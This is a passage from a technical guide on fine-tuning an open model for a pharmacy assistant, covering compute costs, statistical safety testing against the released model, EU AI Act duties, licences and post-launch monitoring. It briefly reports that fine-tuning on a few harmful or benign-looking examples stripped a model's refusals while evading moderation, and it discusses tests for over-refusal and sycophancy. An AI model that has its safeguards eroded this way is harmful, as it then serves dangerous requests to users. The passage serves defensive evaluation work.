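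DPO itself takes little computation at this size. In an example log from Thinking Machines, a batch of 255 pairs took 28 seconds on a one-billion-parameter model, so 5,000 pairs would take about nine minutes. Larger models take longer, and a developer should allow for several runs. The guide suggests starting with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. These values don't carry over to every variant. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* used a $\beta$ of 5 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for its DPO runs.

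Reinforcement learning costs much more. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 H200 GPUs for most of their runs on an 8-billion-parameter model. Grading can add little to this cost, depending on the model used. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading 96,000 medical answers would cost about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and almost $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. A team running Gemma on its own hardware could grade them in about 14 hours on one H100 GPU.

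A small team can match a large developer on one well-defined quality in its own field, where its experts may well be better judges than general raters. It can also afford as many model-made labels as it can use. It can't match the range of prompts that millions of users supply, or the human judgements that, according to Lambert, leading developers still treat as a competitive advantage. It also can't afford long reinforcement learning runs like Ai2's for Olmo 3.1, which took 28 days on 224 GPUs, or about 150,000 GPU-hours. Because of these limits, most outside developers can't rebuild an assistant's whole character, but they can change a few traits. They should disturb the rest of the released model's behaviour as little as possible.

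## Testing a fine-tuned model before deployment

The original developer's safety results apply to the weights it tested, and fine-tuning changes those weights. Even a little fine-tuning can invalidate the results. Stanford HAI reports that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, led it to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Training on 10 to 100 examples that were written to make the model more responsive, but were not explicitly harmful, had a similar effect, and moderation tools didn't flag those examples. So a provider can't guarantee that a tuned model is safe by screening its customers' training data.

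The effects of fine-tuning vary so widely that tests of other people's fine-tuned models don't help much, and outside developers have to test their own. Yoshida and colleagues point out that safety testing can be costly, incomplete and burdensome to repeat for every variant, so it helps to write the test plan as a script that anyone on the team can rerun.

### Comparing with the model before fine-tuning

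A published score is a poor baseline because it depends on the prompt and settings used in the test. Llama 2, for example, refused far fewer harmless requests without Meta's default system prompt than with it. A developer who tested a tuned model without that system prompt, then compared the result with Llama 2's score with it, could mistake the effect of removing the prompt for an improvement from fine-tuning.

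The developer should compare the tuned model with the released one, using the same system prompt, chat template, temperature, length limit, documents and filters for both. If the product will use compressed weights to save memory, the test should use them too. The same version of the same judge should grade all the answers without being told which model wrote them.

It is also worth testing the released model with the best prompt the team can write. If it scores within a point or two of the tuned model, the pharmacy can skip fine-tuning and its risks.

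### What to test

| Behaviour | Public tests | Known faults |
|---|---|---|
| New task | Usually none that fits, so the developer writes its own | Questions that resemble the training data flatter the model |
| Instruction following | IFEval, IFBench | Both cover only what a program can check, such as word counts, and many developers train on similar prompts |
| General ability | MMLU-Pro, MATH, HumanEval | The questions may be in the training data |
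| Harmful requests | StrongREJECT, HarmBench, HEx-PHI, WildJailbreak | Developers may have trained on the public prompts, and AI judges make mistakes |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | XSTest, OR-Bench | XSTest is small; a model wrote OR-Bench's prompts, and some may deserve a refusal |
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | Some recent models score near 0% on SycophancyEval; ELEPHANT relies on an AI judge |
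| Confidence against accuracy | SimpleQA, with the model stating its confidence | It covers short factual questions, which may not resemble the product's |
| Variety | NoveltyBench | A model decides which answers count as different |
| Conduct unrelated to the training data | The open-ended questions of Betley and colleagues; Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool | The questions are few, and Petri's results depend on the model that plays the user |

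Joshi and colleagues assembled a test suite with nine categories, covering instruction following, general ability and harmful requests. The suite is a good start, but it has no separate test of sycophancy, calibration or variety.

Older tests need particular care. MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, is still common, although Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. AdvBench, an early set of harmful requests, contains many near-duplicates. A flawed test can still reveal a change between two models, but its score is weak evidence of how safe either one is.

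A large test set can still have few prompts in some categories. In the tests by Yoshida and colleagues, 327 prompts concerned violence but only 20 concerned political persuasion. On their five-point scale, one answer changing from refusal to full compliance raises the average for political persuasion by 0.2, more than twice the largest shift counted as "largely unchanged". The same change would raise the average for violence by 0.01.

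A single score can also mislead on calibration. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for picking out the doubtful answers. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects this weakness. Lower is better, and this model scores 0.21. A model that is also right 70% of the time, but states 90% confidence in its right answers and 20% in its wrong ones, scores 0.019.

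The pharmacy should add its own prompts to every category. For example, it should pair "What is the most paracetamol I can take in a day?" with "How much paracetamol would kill someone?", because a model that answers both or refuses both has failed.

### How many prompts

Suppose the released model refuses 95% of dangerous questions, and the pharmacy wants to notice if the tuned one refuses only 90%. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, known as 80% power. If each model gets its own random set of prompts, each set needs

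$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times(0.0475+0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

prompts, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Smaller falls are much harder to detect. A fall to 92.5% would take about 1,470 prompts per model.

Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which only the released model gives a good answer, and $c$ the share on which only the tuned model does. The fall is $b-c$, and the number of prompts is

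$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[(b+c)-(b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}$$

Each row below has the same fall of five points.

| Only the released model is right | Only the tuned model is right | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 150 |
| 6% | 1% | 210 |
| 7% | 2% | 275 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 430 |

In the last row, the two models' mistakes are unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed. A tuned model normally shares many of its parent's mistakes, so 200 to 300 prompts is a reasonable number for detecting a fall of this size.

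The result then depends on the prompts where the models differ. Suppose that out of 300 prompts, the tuned model gets 18 wrong that its parent got right, and 3 right that its parent got wrong. If training had made no difference, each of those 21 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.15% of the time. For a split of 8 to 3, the figure is 23%, which is too high to count as evidence of a fall in accuracy.

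Even a model with a perfect score may give harmful answers. If it gives one with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is about 5% when $p$ is 1%, so 300 harmless answers can't rule out a failure rate just below 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless answers.

These calculations assume that every prompt is a separate piece of evidence. If the 300 prompts are really 30 questions with ten rewordings each, and the correlation between rewordings is 0.5, they carry about as much information as

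$$\frac{300}{1+(10-1)\times 0.5} \approx 55$$

independent prompts. No failures would then allow a true rate of more than 5%. Asking the same question several times has a similar limit. It averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't cover more of what customers might ask.

### Setting the pass rule in advance

A team should write down what counts as passing before it sees any results, because after weeks of work on a model it will find reasons to excuse a bad one. It should also keep the prompts used to choose between versions separate from those used for the final test. Joshi and colleagues separated them for every test except tool use, whose 97 questions they considered too few to split. They found that using all the questions for both purposes didn't change their conclusions about training methods. Reusing prompts is riskier when deciding about one model, because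 a single lucky score can change the decision.

Failing to find a significant fall isn't a good enough rule, since a small test will seldom find one. The pharmacy should ask instead whether the worst plausible fall is acceptable:

$$(b-c) + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)-(b-c)^2}{n}} \;\le\; \text{limit}$$

The factor of 1.645 allows a 5% chance of passing a model that is exactly at the limit. Suppose that, out of 400 prompts, the tuned model gets 10 wrong that its parent got right and 6 right that its parent got wrong. The measured fall in accuracy is 1 percentage point, and the worst plausible fall is 2.6 points. The model passes if the limit is 3 points and fails if it is 2. With the same percentages on 100 prompts, the worst plausible fall would be 4.3 points, and the model would fail under either limit.

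The pharmacy's rule might look like this. The numbers are invented, and another product would need different ones.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Answering dose questions | 400 | Gain of at least 10 points over the released model with its best prompt |
| Questions about lethal doses | 300 | No harmful answers |
| Other harmful requests | 400 | Worst plausible fall of 3 points |
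| Harmless questions with alarming words | 400 | Worst plausible fall of 3 points in helpful answers |
| Each of the other categories | 300 | Worst plausible fall of 5 points, after converting each answer to pass or fail |

Strict rules reject some good models. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 500 tries would fail the lethal-dose test 45% of the time. If a tuned model were no worse than its parent and the two differed on 4% of prompts, it would fail a 400-prompt test with a 3-point limit about 9% of the time. Over nine such tests, it would more likely than not fail at least once.

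The rule can therefore allow one retest on fresh prompts after a narrow failure, which raises the chance of passing a model exactly at the limit from 5% to about 10%. If retests were unlimited, an unacceptable model could eventually pass by chance.

### When the model fails

If scores in several categories have dropped together, the pharmacy should retrain at a lower learning rate and consider how well each version retains the original model's abilities when choosing one. The data is ready, so another run takes little extra work.

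If only one behaviour has worsened, repair is more promising. The pharmacy can add examples of that behaviour or distil it back from the released model. Restoring lost refusals can easily bring back needless ones, so the pharmacy has to run the whole suite again, with prompts it didn't use to diagnose the fault.

Prompting is the sensible choice when the tuned model is only slightly better than the original with a good prompt, or when a second attempt at fine-tuning also fails. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but the pharmacy still has to test how it affects the answers.

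### Who answers for the changed model

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for models and for the products built on them, which it calls AI systems. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the model and the system can have different providers, each with its own obligations. A pharmacy that builds an assistant may be the provider of the system, and if it fine-tunes the model, it may also become the provider of a new model.

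Fine-tuning a model is very unlikely to make a developer its provider under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), that happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A developer who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of $10^{23}$ operations instead, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original is classified as posing systemic risk.

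Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, $2.4\times10^{23}$. If the pharmacy trains this model twice on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens, it uses $2.4\times10^{17}$ operations, a millionth of the threshold. Even under the fallback figure, it would need to train on almost 700 billion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications now reach the threshold and says its approach may change.

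A company that does cross it has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the company takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The threshold is a poor guide to safety, because training on ten harmful examples falls far below it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that a smaller modification complies. With hosted fine-tuning, it can even be unclear who counts as the modifier. The Commission suggests that control of the weights, which the hosting company usually has, may be an important factor.

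The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as the basis for enforcement. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission has had enforcement powers over model providers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, currently prefers technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short.

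Most outside developers have more reason to watch the rules on high-risk systems. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start of those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

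CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a new use can make a system high-risk. An assistant that repeats the dose on a packet is probably not a medical device, but one that works out a dose for a particular patient could be. In June, the AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility divides along the supply chain.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers software, and it treats a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as the product's manufacturer. The original developer may therefore not be liable for harm caused by a pharmacy's fine-tune.

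The Act also requires model providers to supply documentation of a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, and providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. Providers of many of the open models that people fine-tune today therefore don't have to supply this documentation yet.

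### Licences and usage policies

| Terms | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Keep the copyright and licence notice when distributing the model |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3, OLMo 3 | When distributing the model, include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.1 | Display "Built with Llama", start a distributed model's name with "Llama", and follow Meta's acceptable use policy |
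| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 3 | Pass Google's use restrictions on to recipients and mark changed files |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses don't restrict what the model is used for, and they require little of a company that only runs the model on its own servers. The Llama and Gemma terms are broader because they also cover products that offer the model as a service. Llama's naming rule also applies to other models that a developer trains on Llama's outputs.

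Meta's licence also requires companies to ask for permission if they had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence with that kind of user limit doesn't count as open-source, so Meta can't rely on the exemption from documentation. The Llama 4 licence doesn't grant companies based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models, so a European pharmacy should check the terms before it trains anything.

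Usage policies can limit what the product is allowed to do. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 bans the unlicensed practice of medicine. OpenAI's usage policies, as of October 2025, ban tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. OpenAI also forbids customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, which matters to anyone who uses OpenAI's models to generate training examples or preference labels. These policies change, so the developer should save the version it agreed to.

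### After launch

Customers will ask questions that the tests didn't cover, so each month the pharmacy should have pharmacists grade a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed, plus an extra sample on risky subjects. Complaints are useful but can't replace this grading, because few customers complain about being flattered.

Running the same few hundred test prompts every week can reveal changes in the model. Running them ten times before launch shows how much the score varies by chance, and a later score outside that range is a reason to investigate. When the model runs on a pharmacy's own servers, the cause of such a score is often a software update, an edited system prompt or a new document that the assistant can consult.

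The provider of a hosted model may have replaced it without changing its name. A customer can guard against this by requesting a dated version, where the provider offers one, and recording the version identifier returned with each answer. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now has a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, which they can use if the original developer won't explain a change. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists a voluntary template that the Commission plans for monitoring high-risk systems after launch.

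Once a provider shuts a model down, as OpenAI is about to do with several, nobody can run it again for comparison. The pharmacy should therefore store its training data, its test prompts, and the answers of both the released and the tuned model while it still can. When a replacement arrives, one judge can grade both the new and the stored answers by the original pass rule. The pharmacy should first test the replacement with only a prompt, since a newer model may no longer need the fine-tuning.
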